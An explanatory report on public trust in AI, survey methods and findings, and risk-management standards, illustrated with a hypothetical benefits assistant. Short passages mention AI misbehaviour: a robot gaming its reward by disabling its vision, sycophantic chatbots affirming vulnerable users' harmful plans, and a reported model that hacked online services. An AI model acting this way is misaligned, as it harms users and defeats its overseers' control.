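# Public trust in AI and the safety standards needed to prevent unintended harmful behaviour

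## What trust, unintended harm and safety standards are

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the willingness of ordinary people to rely on AI systems, and on the institutions around those systems, where a failure could hurt them. People now encounter AI when they apply for a job, ask about a symptom or claim a benefit, and they usually cannot check its answers themselves. Regulators, standards bodies and developers have developed written standards, tests before release, outside audits and monitoring in use to keep such systems from doing harm. These methods can also help the public tell which systems deserve their trust.

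The science of trustworthy AI does not yet adequately cover some severe risks, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety published it after a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries.

Suppose a government website has an AI assistant that advises people on state benefits and holds 10 million conversations a year. A claimant asks it whether she qualifies for housing support and acts on the answer. If the answer is wrong, she may lose months of payments.

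### Trust and trustworthiness

Researchers on trust in AI commonly borrow their definition from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because they expect that party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party.

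Trust requires willingness, so the number of users is a poor measure of it. Someone with nowhere else to turn may use the benefits assistant without trusting it at all. Predictability is also not enough for trust. As Mayer and colleagues point out, a manager who always punishes people for bringing him bad news is predictable, and that makes his staff less likely to report it.

In their model, trust depends on how people perceive the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular area, so the assistant may handle pensions well but housing support badly. Benevolence means wanting to do good for the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. A claimant may wonder whether the department wants her to get the money or wants to save it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these qualities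 and lack others. For example, a kindly mentor who does not know how the company works can damage a career. Trust also depends on temperament, since some people trust more readily than others before they know anything about the other party.

All of this concerns perceptions, which can be wrong. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate dwells on trust and neglects trustworthiness, the qualities that would justify reliance whether or not anyone perceives them. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than the disease. People also can't work out whom to trust just from knowing whom others trust. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll that O'Neill cites, 90% of British respondents said they generally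 trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. Those figures describe attitudes to two professions and don't help a patient who has doubts about a particular doctor.

Evidence of trustworthiness is harder to get, partly because people who are untrustworthy have to hide it. In another talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill rejects "more trust" as an aim. She wants people to trust only those who are trustworthy, which requires judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

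Engineers had met the same problem with autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, recall the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. That is over-trust: trust beyond what the system can do. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. This is under-trust, though Lee and See call it distrust. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system performs. (Lee and See also use "misuse" for over-reliance. In AI safety the word nearly always means deliberate abuse.)

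A person's trust can be about right on average but wrong in a particular case. Suppose the assistant answers 99 in 100 pension questions correctly, but 80 in 100 questions about housing support. If a claimant has had good pension advice from it and relies on it just as heavily for housing, her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity. Specific trust tracks how well a system performs each function, and how that changes over time. Changes over time matter for AI because a developer can replace the model behind a website overnight, and people then carry over the trust they built up last year to a system they have never tried.

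### Trusting a machine or relying on it

Mayer and colleagues wrote about relationships between people, and their definition assumes that the trusting person sees the other party as acting of its own will. Whether software qualifies is in dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is.

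*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argued that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. The main accounts of trust agree that if A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, thinks B competent, and is vulnerable if B fails. AI can meet those conditions. But on the accounts that Ryan thinks adequate, B must also be capable of betraying A, and A must expect B to act out of goodwill or a commitment to what B owes A. Ryan argues that AI does not meet these further conditions, because software has no feelings from which goodwill could come and nobody can sensibly blame it. Its failures are like a lift breaking down, which disappoints people but does not make them feel betrayed.

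Ryan argues that a theory that treats trust as pure prediction, which would allow for trust in AI, is too broad. He borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him while the sanctions last, but that is not the same as trusting him.

He was criticising the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines asked for trustworthiness in the technology itself as well as in the people and organisations behind it. The worry is that once everyone calls AI trustworthy, its makers can more easily disown the damage it does. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) raises the same concern and proposes focusing instead on trust in relationships mediated by AI.

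Not everyone accepts Ryan's conclusion. Lee and See define trust so that it can apply to a person or a machine. They adapt the human qualities to machines, so ability becomes performance, integrity becomes process (how the automation works) and benevolence becomes purpose (why its designers built it). The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh allows for "quasi trust" in machines that appear to people as social beings, but Ryan dismisses this as misplaced trust.

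Newer systems have complicated the argument. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) contrasts a proposal by Askell and colleagues for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI". Askell and colleagues treat Claude as something that can appropriately be trusted, so the concept of honesty applies to it. Bengio's case for safety depends on preventing agency, and a system without agency could be neither honest nor dishonest. The paper takes no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person. It grants that Simion and Kelp's rival account of trust, if it succeeded, would extend honesty even to Scientist AI.

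Ryan accepts that an eBay user can trust the company and its staff while only relying on its algorithms. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) is the most useful reply for a regulator, and it accepts much of Ryan's argument but looks beyond the company. Knowles and Richards argue that most members of the public never choose to use AI but are subject to it, often without knowing. The parents whom Dutch tax officials wrongly pursued over childcare benefits, with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, had not chosen to use it. Since nobody can assess every system that affects them, people trust or distrust the wider set of rules and the bodies with the power to enforce them. Patients trust a doctor they have never met in much the same way, because the doctor's white coat stands for an institution. Knowles and Richards insist that trusting these rules and bodies is different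 from trusting the companies. In their view, if organisations use untrustworthy AI, the institutions that should have regulated them have failed too.

*The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) reports that trust in AI depends at least partly on how trustworthy the organisation developing it seems, but is not simply a proxy for trust in its developers. People who lose trust in an algorithm can also lose trust in the organisation behind it.

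For practical purposes, trust is the willingness to rely on a system or institution when its failure could harm the person relying on it. This definition uses the word as the engineers do, but it keeps Ryan's point about responsibility because questions about motive still go to those who have motives. A claimant can trust the assistant's software to get the housing rules right, but would have to look to the department, its supplier and the regulator to judge whether anyone wants claimants to receive what the law owes them.

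### Harm that nobody intended

Unintended harmful behaviour is anything an AI system does that causes harm and that neither its developer nor its user wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) supplied much of the subject's vocabulary. It describes the harm as "accidents" and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Unintended harm can come from a badly specified goal. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for finding no mess in an office, the robot may disable its own vision and so earn a perfect score. A benefits assistant whose developer rewarded short conversations might learn to hurry people away.

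An AI system with the right goal can still make mistakes when conditions differ from those in its training. Cleaning methods that a robot learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor. An assistant trained on last year's benefit rates may keep quoting them fluently after the government has changed them. Amodei and colleagues were particularly concerned about errors like this, which give the user no sign that anything is wrong.

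Unintended harm can also occur when designers know the right goal but cannot afford to check the system against it often. If an assistant has 10 million conversations a year, staff who read one in every thousand would read only 10,000.

The office robot is a less useful example of the unintended tendencies that a system picks up in training. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text and then on people's judgements of their answers, and the models pick up habits along with skills. One familiar habit is flattery. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too eager to please. The consequences can be grave. The Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety reports suicides and other incidents among psychologically vulnerable people. In some of these cases, language models confirmed and actively supported harmful beliefs and plans.

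These sources overlap. If people rate agreeable answers more highly and the developer trains on those ratings, then flattery also results from a badly specified goal. The separate label is still useful because an engineer can check a written objective for loopholes, whereas people usually discover a tendency that nobody wrote down only by observing the system's behaviour.

Misuse differs from unintended harm because the person using the system means to do harm. A fraudster who gets the assistant to draft false claims is misusing it, while a claimant who misses a deadline because it gave her the wrong date has suffered unintended harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same distinction and divides unintended harm into two kinds. It uses "accident" for harm that arises without anyone realising the consequences, and "misalignment" for AI systems that knowingly act against their developers'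 intent. Neither developers nor users want either, so both count as unintended harmful behaviour. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as IISD summarises it, also separates malfunctions from malicious use, and lists systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, as a further category.

The difference affects how to protect people. A fraudster adapts to each new safeguard, but the honest claimant does nothing unusual, so testers can look for her problem by imitating ordinary use on a large scale. They will not find everything, and according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the same international report found that no combination of current methods eliminates failures. Somebody therefore has to write down how much failure is acceptable and how to measure it.

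### Standards and conformity assessment

A standard is an agreed document that sets out requirements or test methods for checking a product or an organisation. Committees of experts write many standards under bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. A law binds everyone within its scope, and courts and regulators can punish those who break it, but its language is often general. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from systems it classes as high-risk. A standard can specify what level is appropriate for a particular use and which questions to measure it on.

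Buyers of AI need to know whether a standard concerns the supplier or the product. A management-system standard covers how an organisation works, including who answers for risks, how staff record complaints and when managers review the results. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. A performance standard covers how the product behaves. For example, it might allow the benefits assistant to misstate entitlement in at most one in 1,000 conversations, measured on a fixed set of test cases.

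A supplier could in principle meet a management-system standard and still sell an assistant that is wrong one time in five, provided it had identified the risk, judged it acceptable and followed its own procedures. Performance limits apply only to the version tested, so a good score gives no assurance that anyone will notice if next month's version is worse. Even a good score leaves a lot of harm at this scale, since one wrong statement in every 1,000 conversations comes to 10,000 a year.

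Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets its requirements. Either the provider or an outside body may carry it out. Assessors check an organisation's management by reading records and interviewing staff, and a product's performance by running tests.

A conformity assessment is only as good as the requirements it checks against, whoever carries it out. Systems engineers distinguish verification ("did I build the system right?", in the Singapore glossary) from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Conformity assessment is mostly verification. If the specification requires answers to match official guidance that claimants cannot follow, the assistant can pass every test and claimants will still not get their money.

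A passing result also does little for public trust unless outsiders can understand it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* argues that standards and audits alone cannot impose trust, and O'Neill gives a medical example of why. Doctors must give patients long consent forms that patients often cannot understand. Signing the form protects the doctor from liability but does not help the patient decide whether to trust the doctor.

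## Measuring public trust and finding what it depends on

Finding out whether a standard or a published test result has changed public trust requires measuring trust before and after. Nearly all available measurements come from surveys, and their results depend on what pollsters ask people to trust, which answers they offer and how they find respondents.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most comprehensive surveys so far, a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The researchers questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They defined trust much as Mayer and colleagues did, and measured it with seven questions, including how willing people were to rely on information from an AI system and how willing they were to give it personal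 details so that it could do a task for them.

Nine other questions measured perceived trustworthiness by asking whether AI systems are accurate, helpful, safe and ethically sound. Across the 47 countries, 58% of people saw AI systems as trustworthy, but only 46% were willing to trust them. The gap makes sense, because a person can think well of a system without relying on it and risking harm if it fails.

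Trust also varies with what the AI is used for. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person to questions about AI in general, generative AI (which produces text or images), AI in healthcare, or AI in hiring and promotion. Of those asked about healthcare, 52% were willing to trust the AI, compared with 42% of those asked about hiring and promotion. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers think people may be extending their trust in doctors to AI in healthcare.

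### How questions and samples shape the answer

Many surveys ask only whether people feel positive or negative about AI, which is less specific than asking whether they would rely on it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys of this kind. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended on the question. The Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Another 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, a ratio of nearly six to one. In Quinnipiac University's telephone poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse, a ratio of less than two to one, leaving only 11% for any other answer.

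So a regulator could safely tell a minister that Americans lean negative, but the claim that "six times as many Americans fear AI as welcome it" would reflect Pew's question as much as Americans' views. Comparisons over time need the same care because the wording has changed. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, the ratio was about two to one. Pew then introduced the subject as "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech and pictures as examples, which may have sounded less alarming than AI does now. The change in wording could account for some of the shift, though probably not all of it.

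Questions that name a danger are harder still to interpret. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% said somewhat or very concerned. Roser reasonably takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but someone who has never thought about the risk might also say "somewhat concerned" when a telephone interviewer raises it.

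Two international results that appear to conflict show the effect of a middle option. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), cites a spring 2025 Ipsos poll in which 59% of people across 30 countries thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. A few months earlier, Gillespie and colleagues had found that 42% thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks.

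Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a favourable statement, and 59% did. Gillespie and colleagues asked how the benefits compared with the risks "for you personally", and let people answer that the two were balanced. In that survey, 42% said the benefits were greater, 32% said the risks were greater, and 26% said they were balanced. Among those who didn't choose the middle option, 57% favoured the benefits, which is close to the Ipsos result. The middle option may explain the difference between the surveys, but they also covered different countries, and Ipsos used "drawbacks", a milder word than "risks". The 59% and the 42% are therefore not evidence that opinion changed.

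The two series even show opinion moving in opposite directions. Between 2022 and 2025, Ipsos recorded a rise of 12 points in Germany and 10 points in France in the share of people who thought the benefits were greater. Gillespie and colleagues recorded a fall in both countries between 2022 and 2024 on their own measure. Anyone tracking a trend should use the same question throughout.

Researchers also have to decide how to group the answers. Gillespie and colleagues report that 54% of people are "wary" of trusting AI, combining the 35% who were unwilling to trust it with the 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling. They also report that 64% of people in advanced economies have moderate to high confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, but only 30% had high confidence and the other 34% had moderate confidence. The middle answers therefore count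 as unfavourable in the first figure and favourable in the second. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who sees only the headlines would think that people trust the companies more than the technology.

A well-worded question can't make up for a poor sample. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random, for instance by mailing invitations to random addresses. In an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up to take surveys, often for small rewards, and some click through without reading. Roser used only probability samples and gives an example of why. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% did.

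Gillespie and colleagues recruited through Dynata, which runs large online survey panels. They matched each country's sample to official statistics on age, sex and region, and removed people who failed attention checks. Matching helps, but it can't correct for every difference between people who join survey panels and people who don't. In India, 87% of the respondents had a university degree, and in Nigeria 78% did. The differences between countries held after the researchers adjusted for age and education. Even so, the Indian results are weak evidence about Indians who never went to university, because so few of them took part.

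Each country's sample had about 1,000 people. A truly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a country at 45% and another at 47% are effectively tied.

### Present levels of trust

The differences between rich and poorer countries are far larger. In the 17 emerging economies that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, 57% of people were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in the advanced economies. Nigeria was highest at 79% and Finland lowest at 25%, with Japan almost as low.

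Recent American figures are low for nearly every object of trust. In February 2026, 58% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI not much or not at all, and 35% trusted it a fair amount or more. When YouGov (2026) asked about particular tasks a few weeks later, 32% trusted AI at least a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 23% to make ethical ones. (YouGov draws on an opt-in panel, so the contrast between tasks is safer to rely on than the exact levels.)

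Most Americans also have little or no trust in businesses' use of AI, and Gallup (2026) found that this trust has declined. In the Euronews article *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, Lahiri (2026) reported that surveys in Europe and America show distrust of both the technology and the executives who promote it. A poll by CNBC and Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. According to TechSpot, Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI at 31%. In the YouGov poll, 35% trusted AI itself, but the age groups and questions differ too much for a proper comparison.

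Political party now affects these answers more than it did. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris poll was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026, after the White House had changed hands, the gap was 12 points (Axios, 2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a similar change in opinions of the US government's ability to regulate AI. These changes are hard to explain as calibrated trust, since members of both parties use the same chatbots.

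Young adults' views have also changed. Gallup found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 36% a year earlier. In June 2026, a majority of Americans under 30 told Pew Research Center (2026) for the first time that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Yet in the 47-country survey of 2024 to 2025, younger people were more trusting than older ones. Views may have changed since then, or the United States may differ from other countries.

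Stanford HAI reports that an average of 54% of people across the Ipsos countries trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81% in Singapore and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. In Pew's survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

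The best evidence on governments as users comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. For the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), researchers asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six outcomes:

| Outcome of government use of AI | Share of people confident |
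|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

The shares add up to 223%, so people were confident about 2.2 of the six outcomes on average, but 35% weren't confident about any. Around a quarter of the answers to each question were neutral or "don't know", which suggests that many people had no settled view of something they had barely encountered.

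People expect AI to make government more efficient more readily than they expect it to be fair or careful with their data. Gillespie and colleagues found a similar gap outside government, with 65% of people having faith in AI's technical ability and 52% in its safety and ethics. A claimant using the benefits assistant may therefore believe that it will answer quickly but doubt that the department will handle her data properly. In an earlier OECD survey, from 2024, 44% of people were confident that governments would use AI to assess benefit applications only when it was safe and trustworthy to do so.

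Public trust in AI can differ from trust in government use of AI. Norway was among the most trusting advanced economies in the 47-country survey, with over half its people willing to trust AI systems. But in the OECD's survey, more than 40% of Norwegians were not confident about any of the six outcomes. Estonia, which is well known for its online public services, was similarly sceptical. National figures on trust in AI are therefore a poor guide to whether claimants trust a department's assistant. The department needs to ask claimants about the assistant itself, and preferably about separate functions such as pensions and housing support.

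### Two models of what trust depends on

Researchers look for the causes of trust mainly by checking which other survey answers correlate with it. Gillespie and colleagues compared four possible paths to trust using structural equation modelling, which combines several survey questions into an estimate of each underlying attitude and then estimates how the attitudes are related.

The institutional path covers the belief that current laws and safeguards make AI safe, and confidence that governments, companies, universities and health bodies will use it in the public interest. The second path is the benefits people expect from AI. The third is knowledge, which includes training and people's own estimates of how well they understand and use AI. The fourth is concern about risks. The model also includes a link from trust in AI to acceptance, meaning how far people approve of its use.

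| Path | Coefficient for trust | Direct coefficient for acceptance | Total for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | .62 | .17 | .44 |
| Expected benefits | .23 | .22 | .32 |
| Knowledge | .11 | .12 | .17 |
| Perceived risks | −.08 | −.05 | −.08 |

These coefficients are standardised, so they are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers spread around the average. If two people are alike on the other three paths but one's confidence in institutions is one standard deviation higher, the model predicts that her trust will be .62 of a standard deviation higher. If the standard deviation of trust were 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, that difference would be about 0.9 points. The coefficient does not mean that institutions account for 62% of trust, or that better institutions would persuade another 62% of people.

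The last column of the table adds the indirect path through trust. The coefficient from trust to acceptance is .43, so the indirect path for institutions is .62 × .43, or about .27, and adding the direct .17 gives .44. The gap between institutions and expected benefits is much smaller for acceptance than for trust, which may mean that people accept a useful system even if they don't especially trust it.

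A small standardised coefficient can also mislead, because its size depends partly on how much people differ on the factor being measured. Most people are concerned about the risks of AI, including 79% in advanced economies and 78% in emerging ones. A concern shared this widely does little to explain why one person trusts AI more than another, even if it lowers trust everywhere.

The OECD took the simpler approach of counting how many of the six outcomes each person was confident about, then using regression to see which other answers went with a higher count. People who thought their government would regulate new technologies appropriately were confident in 0.75 more outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people who thought this unlikely. That is a big difference, since the average count was 2.2. Among the other governance questions, the next strongest association was with confidence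 that the government balances the interests of different generations, at 0.4. The figure for trust in how agencies use personal data was 0.25.

The OECD calls confidence in regulation the variable with the greatest effect on attitudes, but familiarity with AI had nearly the same effect. On average, people who felt able to explain AI to others were confident about 0.74 more outcomes than people who didn't know what it was. These groups are the two extremes of familiarity, and only 8% of people were unfamiliar with AI, so explaining it to them would not raise average confidence much.

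Both models fit Knowles and Richards's argument that most people cannot assess AI systems and so look to the institutions around them. They also suit the interests of anyone who wants to sell or introduce more governance. KPMG, which helped fund the Melbourne study, advises companies on governance, although Gillespie's university team carried out the research independently.

### Whether better safeguards would raise trust

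The survey by Gillespie and colleagues does not show that governments can raise trust in AI by strengthening its safeguards. They call institutions the strongest "drivers" of trust, but in their appendix they warn readers not to infer causes, because everyone answered all the questions at one time. The causation could run the other way, since someone who already trusts AI may assume that the rules must be adequate. Or both answers could reflect a person's general readiness to trust. Some people trust more readily than others, as Mayer and colleagues pointed out, and they would tend to give favourable answers about both AI and the law.

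The questions also overlap. One of the four questions on safeguards was whether there were "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI, and a person who distrusts AI would find it hard to agree. Another was whether current law helps to ensure that AI is safe, while the questions on perceived trustworthiness included whether AI is safe to use. The four paths together explain 79% of the variation in trust, which is very high for a model of attitudes, probably in part because people were answering much the same question twice.

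The OECD's model has a milder form of the same problem, since its main predictor and its outcome are both forecasts of how well the government will behave. People who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions were also more optimistic about government AI, by 0.39 outcomes. This is more surprising, because climate policy has no obvious bearing on whether a benefits assistant gets housing support right. The OECD suggests that people may be making a general judgement about whether their government can handle long-term or fast-moving problems. Its model already controls for trust in the national government and the civil service, so the link with regulation is more than approval of whoever is in power. But if the OECD is right about the general judgement, a new AI law would change that judgement only slowly.

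Another difficulty is that some people judge AI safeguards without knowing of any. Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% of people did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, yet 43% thought the existing safeguards were adequate. Even if that 43% included all of the 17% who knew of one, the remaining 26% thought the safeguards were adequate without knowing of any, so their answers can't be judgments of the rules' content.

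The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, a few months before the survey. People in the countries it covers were no more aware of AI regulation than people in other advanced economies, and no more likely to think it adequate, so passing a major law was not enough for the public to notice. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a weak test of the Act's effect, because its first obligations did not apply until February 2025, after the survey had closed.

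A better test is whether trust rises where people come to think more highly of the safeguards. Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By 2024 the share of people willing to rely on AI systems had fallen from 52% to 43%, while the average rating of the safeguards had not changed. A general loss of faith in regulation therefore did not cause the fall in trust.

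People did not always become more willing to rely on AI in countries where the rating of safeguards rose. In South Korea the rating rose from 3.4 to 4.0 out of 7, the largest improvement in any country, but willingness to rely on AI stayed at 4.1. Better-regarded safeguards may do nothing for trust, or they may have protected South Korea from the fall seen elsewhere. In Japan the rating of safeguards rose slightly and reliance fell sharply. Across all 17 countries, the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.3 between changes in the safeguards rating and changes in willingness to rely on AI, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few countries, a correlation that low could easily be due to chance.

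National averages also weaken the idea that trust in government leads to trust in AI. Finns were the least willing of all 47 nations to trust AI systems. Yet in the OECD survey, 56% of Finns expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately, one of the highest figures, and 79% thought public agencies would use their personal data only for legitimate purposes. More generally, the OECD reports that within a country, people who trust the government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust in government are not necessarily more optimistic than others.

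When Gillespie and colleagues asked people what would make them more willing to trust an AI system, an average of 83% said yes to each type of assurance. The right to keep one's data out of the system had the most support, at 86%, and assurance by an independent third party had the least, at 74%. These answers show that people approve of safeguards. They are much less reliable for predicting whether safeguards would increase trust, because agreeing commits people to nothing and few would tell a pollster that monitoring a system's accuracy would put them off. Experiments are better evidence of what causes trust, and researchers have run them on regulation (in seven countries), disclosure and citations.

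The case for safeguards does not depend on whether they raise public trust. If a testing rule stops the benefits assistant from misstating entitlement, claimants are better off whether or not they have heard of the rule. But the surveys don't give a department grounds to promise ministers that the rule will also raise public trust. A rise in trust without any improvement in the assistant would be over-trust.

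### Trust alongside worry

Many people who worry about AI also trust it, so a campaign for trust need not aim to calm them. In the 47-country survey, 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems and 79% were concerned about the risks. Those figures add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of respondents must have been both trusting and concerned. The coefficient of −.08 is consistent with this, since people who worry more trust AI only slightly less. Relying on AI while paying attention to its risks is sometimes called vigilant trust.

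People can be concerned about AI's risks and still be willing to trust it, which is easiest to see in countries where trust is high. People in emerging economies were as concerned about the risks as people in advanced ones, but far more of them were willing to trust AI. China had the lowest level of concern of any country, at 67%, and more than 60% of people there were willing to trust AI. The two groups of economies differed more clearly in expected benefits than in concern, with 90% of people in emerging economies expecting benefits from AI, compared with 79% in advanced ones.

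For someone using the benefits assistant, vigilant trust might mean taking its advice on how to claim but checking the deadline against the official letter. That is closer to calibrated trust than refusing to use the assistant or believing everything it writes. But two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

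A rise in worry therefore isn't necessarily bad. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people who felt worried about AI rose from 49% to 62% in the 17 countries surveyed in both years. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people had used AI more, discovered its limitations and become more careful about relying on it. If so, trust may have become better calibrated as it fell. But the surveys measured only how much people trusted AI, not how well the systems performed, so they don't show whether the change was a sensible correction or an overreaction. To find out which is true of its own claimants, the department would need to compare how much they rely on the assistant with how often it makes mistakes on the same kinds of question.

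Knowledge of AI is associated with higher trust in both models, but it doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The Melbourne measure relies mostly on how well people think they understand AI. In the same survey, 60% said they could use AI effectively, but 61% had no training in it and nearly half did not know that social media platforms use it. A person who overestimates her understanding might trust the assistant more and check it less.

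### After a public failure

There is little evidence on how scandals affect public trust, even though they should be the clearest cases of trust responding to events. The OECD reports that public resistance was a potential challenge in almost half of the government AI projects it reviewed, and that earlier failures of automated decision-making had sometimes contributed to people's concerns. As an example of the damage, it cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which 26,000 families were wrongly accused of fraud. It also mentions the British Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters because of faulty accounting software that involved no AI. It gives no measurement of trust before and after either scandal.

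The Dutch figures in the 47-country project show no obvious loss of trust in AI after the tax authority scandal, over which the Dutch government resigned in January 2021. In late 2022, the average willingness of people in the Netherlands to rely on AI was 4.0 out of 7, the same as in Canada and Japan and slightly above France and Australia. By 2024 it had fallen to 3.6, but so had Canada's. This is only weak evidence that the scandal did little harm to trust, because the comparison has no Dutch figure from before the scandal, and the questions were about AI in general, in healthcare and in hiring, not in tax administration. People may have drawn a narrower lesson about their government.

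News reports can also make it look as if a failure has changed public opinion when nobody has measured a change. TechSpot mentioned Altman's 31% rating alongside the news that an OpenAI model had gone rogue and hacked several online services, though he was the second most trusted of the nine leaders. Without an earlier poll that asked the same age group the same question, we can't tell whether the incident lowered his rating.

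Publicity is also hard to separate from people's own experience, because people can learn that AI makes mistakes without reading about it in the news, for example when a chatbot gives them an invented refund policy. Among people who had experience of the kind of AI they were asked about, 54% told Gillespie and colleagues that they had experienced or observed inaccurate results.

Researchers could separate the two by surveying the same people repeatedly and, after a failure became public, comparing those who had heard about it with those who had not. The 17-country comparison could not do this because it used different people in 2022 and 2024. For the benefits assistant, the department could ask a random sample of claimants the same few questions every quarter, starting before launch. If the assistant later gave thousands of people the wrong deadline, the department would know how far trust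 had fallen, and whether it had fallen only for the function that failed or for everything the department does.

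## Deciding which harms to prevent and how much risk to accept

Someone has to decide which answers count as harmful, and how many to tolerate, before anyone can test the benefits assistant against a limit on harmful answers. In Europe, the main guide to that decision is likely to be the draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC prepared at the European Commission's request to support the EU AI Act. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for public comment until 11 November 2026, and the text can still change before it becomes a harmonised standard.

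The draft requires the provider of an AI system to set objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable, but it does not specify the level. It puts this step before the risk analysis. That order makes sense, because a provider who has already seen the test results will be tempted to set the limit where the system passes.

### From hazards to the risk that remains

iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a sales page for the draft, gives its main definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm means injury or damage to health, or interference with a fundamental right, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. An out-of-date table of benefit rates inside the assistant is therefore a hazard. The harm comes when a claimant believes the old figure, doesn't apply and falls behind with her rent.

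Engineers in other industries have developed ways to list hazards that rely less on what people happen to think of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes several. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. For an answer about entitlement, the team would consider no answer, an amount that is too high and an amount that is too low. Fishbone analysis starts from a bad outcome, such as an eviction, and works back to its possible causes.

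The provider also has to consider foreseeable misuse, which in the draft includes innocent behaviour outside the system's purpose, such as a caseworker pasting the assistant's answer into a formal decision. The draft also requires attention to vulnerable groups, which can include people who depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood, as many claimants would.

The team then estimates how severe and how likely each harm is. Suppose its estimates for three hazards are as follows, with 10 million conversations a year:

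| What goes wrong | Severity | Estimated likelihood | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong office opening hours | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Entitlement understated, so that a claimant loses months of housing support | Serious | 1 in 50,000 | 200 |
| Encouragement of a claimant's suicidal plans | Life-threatening | 1 in 5 million | 2 |

Suppose also that the department has set a limit of one seriously harmful answer in 100,000 conversations, which allows 100 such answers a year. The last two rows add up to 202, so the department has to reduce the risk before launch.

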